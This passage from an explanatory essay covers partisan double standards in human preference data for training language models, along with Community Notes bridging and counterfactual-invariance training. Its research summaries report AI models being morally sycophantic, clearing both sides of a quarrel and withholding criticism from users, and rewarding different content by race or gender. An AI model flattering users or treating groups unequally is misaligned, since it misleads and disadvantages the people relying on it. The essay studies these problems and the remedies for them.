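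No fixed value of b worked because, when b is the same for every judgment, three preferences for the wrong answer outweigh one for the right answer. The right answer comes out ahead only if the judgment in its favour has a b more than three times as high as each of the others. The method therefore depends on how well the judging model recognises bias. It improved results by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the model identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four on which the model was close to guessing.

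The researchers also needed some correct answers to choose t and k, and to reverse the judging model's estimates for biases it consistently got backwards. A developer has no such answers for the leaflet case.

Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping because they considered it a social bias rather than a cognitive one, and they did not test whether the method could correct for favouring one's own side. Such favouritism would be harder to detect than the error in the Linda problem, where the chosen answer is wrong whoever gives it. An impartial person could sincerely call the leafleting trivial, so a judging model given only that answer could not determine whether the rater was biased. It would also need her party affiliation or her judgments of the other party's volunteers.

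The researchers worry that it is paternalistic to let a language model decide that people really prefer something other than what they said. They reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This reply works well for the Linda problem, where probability theory determines the right answer, but less well for partiality. The students who judged both trolley stories rejected racial favouritism, so correcting for it would respect their own standard, but many people would defend favouring their family. If the judging model treated that as bias too, it would be overruling those people rather than correcting them. The developer has to decide which kinds of favouritism count as errors before using the method.

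### Who may be dropped or corrected

Whether a developer is entitled to drop or correct a rater depends on which of Coyne's three roles the rater has: extending the developer's judgment, giving evidence or exercising authority. If the rater gives evidence, the answer also depends on whether it is about a fact or about what the community believes. The table applies these roles to a rater who condemns leafleting only when the other party does it.

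| The rater's role | May the developer drop her? | May he correct her judgments? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designer's judgment | Yes, if she often departs from it | Yes |
| Giving evidence about a fact | Only if her answers carry no useful information | Yes, by allowing for her bias |
| Giving evidence about the community's views | No, if she belongs to a representative sample | No, because her double standard is one of those views |
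| Exercising authority | No | No, but he may ask her to reconsider |

The first role gives the developer the most freedom. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with themselves as a rough cut-off when choosing raters. A developer in this role who wants one standard for both parties can drop a rater who won't apply it.

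When a rater is giving evidence about a fact, dropping her can waste useful information. Suppose she condemns 40% of her own party's serious breaches and 5% of its trivial ones, but 95% and 70% of the other party's. If half of all breaches are serious, her condemnation of her own party raises the probability that a breach is serious from 50% to 89%, while her condemnation of the other party raises it only to 58%. A developer who knows this can give more weight to her condemnations of her own party.

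A developer has the least freedom to remove raters when their role is to act as an authority. Coyne compares a representative panel of raters to a small legislature, and argues that it makes little sense to treat people as legitimate stakeholders and then remove them for disagreeing with each other or with the designers. Coyne also recommends this role for politically controversial questions, where party loyalty is likely to matter most, so removing raters who reverse is hardest to justify where a developer would most want to do it.

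A developer could exclude some raters without undermining the panel's authority. A court can dismiss a juror before the trial because she is the defendant's sister, but it can't dismiss her because it dislikes her verdict. Similarly, a developer could exclude people with money at stake before they rate anything. He could not exclude everyone who supports a political party, because the remaining panel would no longer represent the public.

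A filter can also make a panel unrepresentative without changing its demographics. In PluriHarms, age, race, education and politics barely predicted who was inconsistent, so dropping the inconsistent half would probably have left the panel's demographics much the same. But its average harm rating would have risen by about 6.6 points. A developer who published only the demographics could say that a cross-section of the public had set the standard, even though the developer's own filter had made it stricter. Coyne calls such a mismatch between description and practice misattribution, and warns that it can make developers seem less responsible for a model's behaviour than they are.

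### Asking raters to review their answers

Asking a rater to reconsider avoids overruling her, but it works only if she notices the problem. Research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another, suggests she may not.

Wu tested this with 50 online participants, who each chose the better AI response in 20 pairs. After some of these choices, participants were shown a response labeled as their choice and asked to explain why it was better. Four times per person, it was the response they had rejected. Participants failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

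The 91% probably overstates how many people noticed nothing. A swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly said the response was not the one they had chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, though they had not objected to any swap at the time. Some written explanations also fitted the original choice better than the response on the page. But a developer who relies on raters to report errors would not have heard about any of these cases.

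The participants were also judging unfamiliar text that they had little reason to care about. People do somewhat better with their own moral and political opinions, catching between a third and a half of the changes in the earlier studies that Wu cites. One of these, *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), used a trick paper survey to reverse two of the moral opinions each person had just given. In that study, 69% of people missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of their original view. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) found Democrats and Republicans equally susceptible to false feedback about their survey answers, so a developer could not expect one party's raters to review their answers better than the other's.

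Checking for a double standard is a different task, because both answers are the rater's own and she has to notice that they conflict. Showing her one old answer and asking whether she stands by it is unlikely to reveal the conflict, since people often defend any answer they believe they gave. Showing her both cases and both answers on one screen would be better, though *Fallible but improvable* suggests that about half of the inconsistency would remain. Teaching raters about bias beforehand might also help, but it had mixed results for self-interest.

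Choice blindness also makes it harder to tell whether a rater endorses her partiality. If she explains why her own party's volunteers deserved more leniency, she may be stating a principle she holds or making up a reason on the spot. Her confidence may be a clue. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* that people in Argentina were less confident about swapped political answers than about their real ones, even when they had not noticed the swap. A developer could ask how sure she is of each answer, but low confidence might only mean that the case is hard. Checking whether she accepts the same reason from a supporter of the other party would give stronger evidence.

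## Community Notes: counting agreement across opposing sides

A developer who drops or corrects raters has to decide whose judgments are at fault. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, avoids that decision. Users write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. Partisans can rate however they like, but X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. Researchers call this approach bridging.

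In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) describe Community Notes as the largest crowdsourced fact-checking system so far. They analysed 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes by about 1.07 million people. Meta has adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

At first, X used a form of majority rule. A note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said it was, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. But raters tended to approve of notes by people who shared their politics, so a large enough group could publish any note it favored. X switched to bridging in February 2022.

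The simplest kind of bridging ranks each item by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used this method alongside X's with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024. The process produced joint statements that at least 84% of participants on every side supported, though peacebuilders are probably more willing to agree than most people. Ranking by the least favourable group requires organisers to know each participant's group, whereas X's method infers the groups from the ratings.

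### Separating shared support from partisan support

X records "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and its main model predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = global average + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater position × note position)

The global average is the same for every rating. Leniency is how readily a rater calls notes helpful, and helpfulness is how highly a note is rated regardless of who rates it. Each rater and note has a position on a single scale, which is positive for one side, negative for the other and near zero for neutral raters and notes. The product of a rater's and a note's positions is positive if they are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative if they are on opposite sides, which lowers it.

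The algorithm assigns raters the positions that best predict their ratings, so people who have judged the same notes alike end up close together. Raters never tell the system their politics, but Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 13-country study in which the resulting scale matched the left-right divide. A developer could therefore use this method to balance the two sides without asking raters which party they support.

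Suppose that raters sit at +1 and −1, that the global average and leniency are zero, and that no penalties apply. If only the raters at +1 find a note helpful, its helpfulness plus its position must equal 1, and its helpfulness minus its position must equal 0, so both are 0.5. The table compares this note with two others.

| Average rating at +1 | Average rating at −1 | Shared support (helpfulness) | Partisan slope (position) |
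|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The size of each side doesn't affect shared support here. If 90 raters were at +1 and 10 at −1, the note in the top row would have 90% approval, enough to pass under the old majority rule, but its shared support would still be 0.5. Shared support is the midpoint between the two sides, so the note in the bottom row scores 0.7, the same as a note that averages 0.7 on both sides.

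To be published, a note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5. The one-sided note in the example just fails the position test. In practice it would probably fail on helpfulness too, because the real model also subtracts the global average and each rater's leniency, and penalises large values. X applies further checks, such as requiring at least four "helpful" ratings from each side.

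The penalties prevent strong conclusions from little evidence. The penalty on helpfulness has a weight of 0.15, five times the 0.03 on positions. This matters most when only one side has rated a note. Suppose many raters at +1 have found a note helpful and nobody at −1 has seen it. These ratings fit a helpful note, a partisan note or some mixture equally well. Equal penalties would split the credit evenly between helpfulness and position, but X's penalties assign about 0.17 to helpfulness and 0.83 to position. Ratings from one side therefore raise a note's helpfulness score only a little until the other side has rated it.

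It is harder to show that bridging selects better notes than majority rule did. Bertani and colleagues had ten people judge 160 notes, half from before X switched to bridging and half from after. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference could be chance, and other things about X changed over the same period. They also found that contributors divided less cleanly into two opposing camps after the switch, although a larger share of the interactions between them was negative. The evidence that the notes are accurate is better. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate.

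### Notes that never reach the threshold

X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared, when most people who will see the post have already seen it. Many of the others lack ratings, not support. Laprevotte shows that the penalty on helpfulness has the same effect as starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero:

helpfulness = average support × k / (k + 9)

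Here k is the number of real ratings, and average support is the average of those ratings after subtracting the model's other terms. With 10 ratings, a note needs average support of 0.76 to reach the 0.40 threshold, but with 50 ratings it needs only 0.47.

In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the algorithm, about 530,000 unpublished notes met every other main condition. About a third of them would have reached the threshold with enough further ratings like the ones they already had. But among the notes in this group that were at least six months old, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after their first day.

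Laprevotte proposes publishing by precedent instead. The rule summarizes the evidence for each note in eight numbers, four for each side: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the centre. To be published, a note must have evidence at least as good on all eight numbers as that for five notes X has already published. It must also have a minimum amount of support, and no rejected note may have had evidence at least as good as its own. Finally, it must still pass if one strongly negative rating is added.

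Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It would have published 75% of the notes that X published, typically about an hour sooner. It would also have published 35,945 notes that X did not. To judge quality, Laprevotte used ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. Of their clear verdicts on the additional notes, 85.8% were "helpful", compared with 86.5% for notes that X published but the rule would not have, and 90.8% for all of X's published notes. The extra coverage would therefore slightly lower the average quality.

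A note can win enough support from both sides to be published and still disappear later, because the algorithm keeps updating its scores for two weeks. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2% of them later disappeared. Once a note was visible, people who usually agreed with its author gave it more positive ratings and people who usually disagreed gave it more negative ones, which seem to have caused many of the disappearances.

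### Disagreements that a single scale misses

Two people may vote for the same party but disagree about whether to trust health agencies, mainstream news or official statistics. X's model gives each rater only one position, so it can't represent both kinds of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it with two positions for each rater and note, and tested it on held-out ratings. The second position reduced prediction error by 6%, while a third made almost no further difference.

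They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions, mainly because notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine have the most extreme positions on it. They also estimated each rater's positions on two scales from eight other topics, and these predicted ratings on COVID-19 and Ukraine much better than a position on one scale did. This is good evidence that a second division extends across topics, but weaker evidence that the division concerns trust, because the second scale in this test only loosely matched the one in the main analysis.

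The second division is closely related to which notes X publishes. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second scale and 11.7% of those that divided them most.

Adding a second scale would not necessarily get these notes published, since their helpfulness scores were low in both versions of the model. X would also have to decide whether to require agreement across both divisions, which would reduce the number of notes published, or across either one, which would increase it. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) add in *Gaming Consensus* that a model with more scales might start bridging differences that don't matter, such as whether people like humour in a note.

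The same problem could arise in preference data. In the leaflet case, raters might differ both in party and in how much they trust election officials. A developer who balanced the panel only by party could still end up with raters who mostly trusted the officials.

### Coordinated groups and weights for raters

Because the system infers people's positions from their past ratings, members of a group can build up rating histories that make them look like opponents, and then all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, simulated such attacks on the main model. Among notes with at least ten ratings and below-average helpfulness scores, they found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% over the threshold. This figure fell to 7.0% when the group could take only the positions that accounts had reached in an earlier simulation.

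They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. Suppose moderate supporters of one party like a note and a more extreme supporter of the same party dislikes it. The model may then estimate that the note appeals more to people further towards the other side, and raise its estimate for the middle of the scale, where the model measures helpfulness.

The simulations left out X's other safeguards, so they don't show how often an attack would succeed. X has since added another safeguard. It calculates a second score using ratings from contributors it asked to rate the note, and doesn't publish the note if the two scores differ too much. This makes manipulation harder because X won't have asked most of a group's accounts. Developers who assign responses to raters at random already have similar protection.

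Publishing by precedent would have mixed effects on manipulation. In Laprevotte's simulations, a single hostile account could suppress 5.6% of the published notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under X's main model. But five accounts working together could get 17.7% of pending notes published, up from 4.0%.

Another proposal is to give more influence to better raters. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, show that favoring raters whose ratings the model predicts well rewards partisanship, because someone who always supports her own side is very predictable. They instead give each rater a number that measures how closely her ratings follow notes' estimated quality, after allowing for her leniency and politics, and multiply each note's helpfulness by it. The average rater has a value of 1, and the bottom 1% have values below about 0.5.

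In a test on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, this method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than X's model to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy meant agreement with each model's own later estimate, so a model that converged quickly on a wrong estimate could still score well. Goyal and colleagues therefore simulated ratings of notes whose true quality they knew. When 30% of the raters were partisan or careless, the method reduced the error by about a quarter. In simulated attempts to suppress particular notes, it reduced how much their scores moved by 8% to 39%.

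These weights might help a developer distinguish careless raters from careful but partisan ones. But they measure agreement with a quality score that comes from the crowd, so if both sides share a mistake, a rater who recognizes it will lose influence.

### Bridging as a reward for language models

To adapt the model to comparisons between two responses, one could split the lead in the Bradley-Terry formula into a shared part and a part that depends on the rater's position. In the earlier panel with a 60% majority for party A, each rater had a 10% chance of condemning her own party's breach and a 90% chance of condemning the other's. For a breach that helps A, the condemning answer has a lead of −2.2 among A's supporters and +2.2 among B's. If the two sides sit at −1 and +1, the shared part is zero, whichever party gains. This removes the majority's double standard but gives the reward model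 no information about which answer is better. A few principled raters near the middle could tip the reward model towards condemning both breaches, as they did when the developer averaged over the two versions.

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using bridging to train language models that write notes. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a note and combine the predictions into a helpfulness score, which would serve as the reward. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a method that trains on which papers attract more citations and does not use bridging.

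Nobody seems to have published a test of a bridging reward model for general-purpose assistants, and the closest work is narrower. Laprevotte describes a system that combines existing notes into "supernotes" and scores them with a trained model of helpfulness. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) breaks preferences down much as Community Notes does, but for the opposite purpose of giving each user what she prefers.

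*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test on X in which left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated notes by language models more positively than notes by people. But Li and colleagues warn that a model trained to maximise such ratings might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, or bland ones that nobody objects to. They suggest also rewarding originality, which might reduce blandness but would not make the notes more accurate.

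Data would be another obstacle. Community Notes can estimate people's positions because many of them rate the same notes. Preference data often comes from a small group of raters, and if only one person rates each pair of responses, the developer can't tell whether that rater's opponents would agree. A reward model could predict the missing ratings, as Li and colleagues suggest, but its predictions would be least reliable for groups with few raters. A developer could start by having a politically mixed panel rate the same responses, then use the ratings to estimate the panelists' positions.

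When no note has enough support, X shows none, but an assistant can't as easily leave a user's question unanswered. If neither "trivial" nor "serious" appeals to both parties, a bridging reward might favour merely telling the user that people disagree. That may be reasonable when the dispute is about values, but it is unhelpful when the user wants to know what the rule is.

### Agreement on one item

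Bridging has a more basic limit as a remedy for double standards. It checks whether opposed people agree about one item, but doesn't check whether anyone applies the same principle to two items. Suppose one note calls the leafleting by party A's volunteers a serious breach, and another says the same about party B's. A's supporters have position +1 and B's have position −1, and the other simplifications from the first example apply. The table gives each note's helpfulness, then its position.

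| Who condemns what | Note about A's breach | Note about B's breach | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side condemns only the other party | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, +0.5 | Neither |
| A's supporters condemn both, B's condemn only A | 1, 0 | 0.5, +0.5 | Only the note about A |
| Both sides condemn both parties | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Both |

In the top row, every rater reverses and the system publishes less. The middle row is worse because A's supporters apply one standard to everyone, which puts their party at a disadvantage. Readers see a correction of A's breach but not of B's. The published note has support from both sides, but the overall result favours the party with the more biased supporters. A reward model that used bridging would likewise learn to penalise A's breach but would learn no clear score for B's.

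The positions of the notes could help a developer spot the problem, because the two notes have opposite positions when each side condemns only the other. If raters instead disagreed about whether leafleting is serious, whichever party did it, the positions would not switch. X rarely has matched pairs of notes to compare, but a developer could write them and average over the two versions.

Bridging also works only if the sides stay the same from one case to the next. Parents who each favour their own child don't form two camps, so a model with one scale, or even two scales, would treat most of their favouritism as noise.

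Finally, the method can suppress a correct judgment because one side rejects it. Suppose records show that B's volunteers had received two warnings, but B's supporters refuse to believe it. A note reporting the warnings might never appear, however good its sources are. Missing notes can also mislead people. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which putting warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. A language model trained only on bridging scores could learn to leave out facts like the volunteers' warnings. A developer would do better to check such facts against the records, and use bridging to choose between accurate answers that differ in tone or emphasis.

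## Training models to answer alike when the people named are swapped

Filtering raters, reweighting them and bridging between them all change the human judgments that reach the reward model. A developer can also measure double standards in the finished model and train it not to apply them. Much of the evidence on how often models apply double standards comes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong.

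### Telling both sides they are right

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o retell 1,591 quarrels from the other party's side, using posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault. Each model tested had to judge the writer of each version either at fault or not at fault. In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing", and the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. GPT-4o found neither woman at fault, while a Gemini model found only the mother at fault.

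Cheng and colleagues call it moral sycophancy when a model clears both parties to a quarrel. Each test pair presents the same quarrel twice, once with each party asking, so a model with a settled view should give the two writers opposite verdicts. On average, the 11 models tested cleared both parties in 48% of pairs. Testing only one side would reveal less, because a model that clears someone the forum blames may simply have different moral standards from the forum's.

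A model that rarely blames anyone, whoever is asking, would also get a high score. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the user's involvement matters. Seven models responded to 200 posts from the same forum, presented first as accounts by an unnamed narrator and then as messages from a user. When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, its reply to the user left out that judgment at rates ranging from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3. Changes in the other direction were much rarer, and Claude made none. But only the prompts about a narrator asked for an evaluation, so that instruction may explain some of the difference.

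Information about the user's mood made most of the models even more lenient. It raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld criticism by 17 to 25 percentage points. Loneliness and distress tended to have the largest effects.

The rewritten posts are another weakness of the benchmark. Wang's five-week student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of them had lost important details. If a retelling leaves out the worst thing its writer did, clearing both parties may be reasonable on the facts given. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

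The rate also depends on how people access a model. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 of the pairs to four models through both the programming interface (API), which developers and most researchers use, and the websites that the public uses. They collected the website answers in May 2026. The table shows how often each model cleared both parties.

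| Model | API | Public website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Chance variation is unlikely to explain these gaps. The researchers submitted every pair to the websites three times, and 91.4% of the classifications were the same each time. They suggest that instructions added by the websites may make models warmer and so more sycophantic, but the experiment couldn't isolate the cause. They also suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony may explain DeepSeek's gap. That seems less likely, because the same company runs both the website and the API. A developer who tests only through the API could badly misjudge what website users see.

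### When the user is the rater

A user who rates advice about her own quarrel is both evaluator and beneficiary. The experiments on self-interest suggest that she will rate an answer too highly if it clears her of blame, and ordinary feedback buttons collect this kind of rating.

Suppose two people who have quarrelled each ask for advice, and 90% of the time each prefers the answer that clears her. A reward model trained on their ratings will favour clearing whoever asks. In the leaflet example, averaging over the two versions cancelled opposite loyalties because supporters of both parties judged each version. Here the average is still 90%, because only the person who gains from the answer has rated it. To correct this, a developer would need ratings from outsiders, or from each person on the advice given to the other.

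Even existing preference datasets, which paid raters often produce, seem to reward flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that such datasets favour several behaviours they count as sycophantic, such as validating users and accepting their framing of a problem. They also tried to reduce sycophancy by rewriting the user's story in the third person and by further preference training, with mixed results.

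### Reward scores that depend on who is named

The reward model can introduce its own double standard. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, October 2026), by a team based mainly at Meta, studies how this happens and how to train against it. The team built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe someone as Black or white, or as female or male. In one pair, the user asks how to reach a long-term savings goal and is introduced as "a white person" or "a black person".

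A model is counterfactually invariant if such a change leaves the substance of its answers the same. For two versions of a prompt, x and x′, and any substantive feature h of an answer, such as a recommendation or a condescending tone, the requirement is:

P(h given x) ≈ P(h given x′)

The answers may differ in wording, names and pronouns. No general procedure can extract every substantive feature from free text, so Demir and colleagues used a reward model's scores as a stand-in. Two sets of answers that are alike in substance should get similar scores.

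They first checked whether the reward model, the publicly available Skywork, was even-handed. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt, kept those that fit the other version without rewording, and scored each one under both prompts. The same response scored an average of 0.24 points higher when the prompt named a white person, and 0.24 points higher when it named a man. The version naming a white person got the higher score in 69% of comparisons, and the version naming a man in 74%.

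This gap is harmless in one common form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to one prompt and rewards each according to how far it scores above or below the group's average. If every response to the white version gets an extra 0.24 points, the average also rises by 0.24, so the extra points cancel out.

A smaller effect remains. Scoring under the white version of the prompt raised responses written for that version by 0.33 points and responses written for the Black version by 0.15. Half the difference, about 0.09 points, is a bonus for matching the group named in the prompt. For gender, the bonus was about 0.15. The reward model therefore slightly favoured different content for different groups, even in responses that did not mention the group.

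A simplified example shows why scoring within one prompt cannot remove this. Suppose the reward model scores a practical answer and an encouraging answer to the savings question:

| Prompt names | Practical answer | Encouraging answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A white person | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| A Black person | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Subtracting each row's average removes the overall advantage of the white version. But the practical answer is still 0.1 above average in the first row and 0.1 below it in the second, so training pushes the model towards practical advice for white users and encouragement for Black users. GRPO also divides each difference by the spread of scores in its row, which turns these small differences into signals of +1 and −1. It never compares the rows, so it can't detect that the model is learning to treat the two users differently.

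### Four ways of linking the two versions

Demir and colleagues tested four training objectives that link the two versions of a prompt. Each adds something to ordinary GRPO or changes its rewards.

Response matching compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the next word under each prompt and penalises differences. This is too strict because it penalises harmless changes such as "he" for "she". It is also too loose, because two answers can share most of their words even when one adds a remark about race.

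Reward symmetrization scores every response twice, once under its own prompt and once under the other prompt after a program has swapped words such as "female" and "male". The reward is the average of the two scores. Averaging lowers the reward for a response that scores well for only one group, but it doesn't penalise the gap itself. A response that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats one that scores 5 under both prompts.

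Reward expectation matching instead penalises any difference between the average scores of the responses to the two prompts. But Bradley-Terry scores from different prompts have no common scale, so a reward model could add ten points to the score of every response to the male prompt without fitting its training data any worse. The penalty would then count this arbitrary offset as a difference in quality.

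The best method overall, transformed reward expectation matching, avoids this by comparing both sets of responses under the same prompt. Call the responses to the female prompt y and the responses to the male prompt y′, and write τ for the program that swaps the gendered words. With r for the reward score and E for an average over responses, the penalty is:

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

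The first half of the penalty compares the average scores, under the female prompt, of the responses written for it and the rewritten responses to the male prompt. The second half does the same under the male prompt. If the averages are 6.0 and 5.2 under the female prompt, and 6.4 and 6.0 under the male one, the gaps are 0.8 and 0.4, and the penalty is 0.8²/2 + 0.4²/2 = 0.40. Adding ten points to every score under the male prompt would leave both gaps unchanged.

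Training lowers the penalty by reducing the probability of responses that widen the gaps, while the usual reward still favours good answers. But the penalty compares only average scores, so it would be zero if men got technical advice and women got reassurance, provided the reward model scored both equally under each prompt.

The swapping program can turn "her manager" into "his manager" without changing "Black Friday", but it doesn't swap people's names. It would therefore miss the cue in the trolley and lifeboat experiments, where only a name such as Tyrone suggested the victim's race.

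### Results of the training

The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with about 4 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it on 10,000 prompts that did not mention people, so that it would start out as even-handed as possible. The resulting model was even-handed but not very helpful. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on pairs in which race or gender should make no difference, using either ordinary GRPO or one of the four objectives. They tested it on pairs not used in training.

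Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful, judging by the reward model's scores on prompts that did not mention race or gender. It also produced the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. On free-form answers, it did worst on all four qualities measured: giving the same advice, assuming the same ability, keeping the same tone and avoiding needless remarks about the person's group.

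All four alternatives reached about the same helpfulness as ordinary GRPO and were more even-handed. Transformed reward expectation matching did best on free-form answers, and its remaining failures were mostly unnecessary comments or disclaimers. But none of the four was as even-handed as the starting model, because they only slowed the growth of the bias.

Response matching did well on the forced-choice tests but much worse on free-form answers. Asked about savings, a model trained this way stressed to the white user that race has no bearing on saving, but recommended Black-led institutions to the Black user and offered statistics about Black savers. BBQ, a multiple-choice test designed to reveal stereotypes, barely distinguished between the methods, so a developer who used it alone could have concluded that ordinary GRPO did no harm.

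Three language models judged the free-form responses one at a time, so each had to infer how the answer would look for the other group. This separate evaluation makes unequal treatment hard to notice. The judges' agreement beyond chance was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because most of their scores were near the top of the scoring range. Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise but would not correct an error that all three judges shared. Having a judge compare both responses would be a useful check.

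### Deciding when identity matters

A model should not ignore identity in every case. Demir and colleagues sorted their 2,582 pairs into three groups, which the table describes.

| Label | Pairs | What the two answers should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same substance | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Differ where identity is relevant | Notable female or male filmmakers |
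| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

A pair also counted as dependent if race or gender changed a health risk, or if the user asked about a resource that differed between groups. Domain experts helped write the policy, and the language model GPT-5.6 Sol applied it to each pair. The researchers acknowledge that the labels rest on contestable moral judgments, so they plan to release the pairs but not their scoring rubrics.

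People could disagree about how to label the savings question. The researchers labelled it invariant, but a Black user might welcome a list of organisations that help Black savers. Someone who thinks so would label the pair agnostic and object less to the two answers above. The training method can't settle this disagreement because it takes the labels as given.

The team also trained models on a mixture of prompts, applying the penalty only to invariant pairs. This largely preserved the quality of free-form answers where identity mattered, while ordinary GRPO made those answers worse. But on multiple-choice questions that called for different treatment, the model trained with the best penalty did worse than the ordinary GRPO model, and its DiscrimEval gap was just as large. So a model can partly learn when identity is relevant, but the benefit is smaller when the training data include both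 kinds of case.

### From group names to gains and losses

In most of these pairs, nobody gains at anyone else's expense. For example, giving a white cook a recipe takes nothing from a Black cook. The results are good evidence that reward models react to group names and that training can reduce the effect, but they are weaker evidence about judgments of who should gain.

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to judgments about who benefits, since a prediction about credit default could decide who gets a loan. The researchers gave three models pairs of profiles from datasets on income, reoffending and credit default, changing only the person's sex or race within each pair. When the models answered immediately, they gave different answers within about 1.7% of the 41,404 pairs, compared with about 8.6% when they reasoned first. Reasoning removed the difference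 in 620 pairs but introduced one in 3,508 others.

These reversals differ from a loyal rater's because many of them seem to offset each other. Reasoning changed the gap between the groups' overall results by at most 3.5 percentage points, and not in a consistent direction. The models may have been unstable rather than partial. Comparing these results with the effect of a wording change unrelated to race or sex would help show which. Either way, asking a model to think first is not a reliable remedy, although Wang found less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 than in its V3 (49% against 66%).

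The Meta team's penalty could in principle apply to the leaflet case. In the earlier panel, with 60% of raters supporting party A, the reward model scored "trivial" 0.32 points higher than "serious" when A gained, and 0.32 points lower when B gained. If the language model always gave the higher-scoring verdict, each gap in the formula would be 0.32 and the penalty would be about 0.10. The penalty would fall to zero if the model gave both parties the same mix of verdicts, whether that was always "trivial", always "serious" or a coin toss. Like averaging over the two versions, it can therefore make a model consistent but can't supply the right standard.

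It might also be too weak. If responses differed only in their verdict, GRPO's division by the spread would turn the 0.32-point lead into a difference of at least 2. At the Meta team's weight of 0.1, the opposing correction would be at most about 0.02, so a developer would have to increase the weight greatly. In the team's experiments, even doubling it to 0.2 reduced both helpfulness and the judges' scores, though the best weight for political cases could be different.

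The labels would be harder to assign too. Most people can agree that race is irrelevant to a recipe, but they often disagree about whether a family tie or a protest's cause is relevant. For family ties, the developer would also have to swap the whole relationship rather than the names.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI test for political bias

Political bias is closer to the leaflet case, and both companies have published tests for it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, for example with Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The requests range from persuasive essays to jokes. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades whether the two responses are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also checks whether they acknowledge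 opposing views and whether either one refuses to help.

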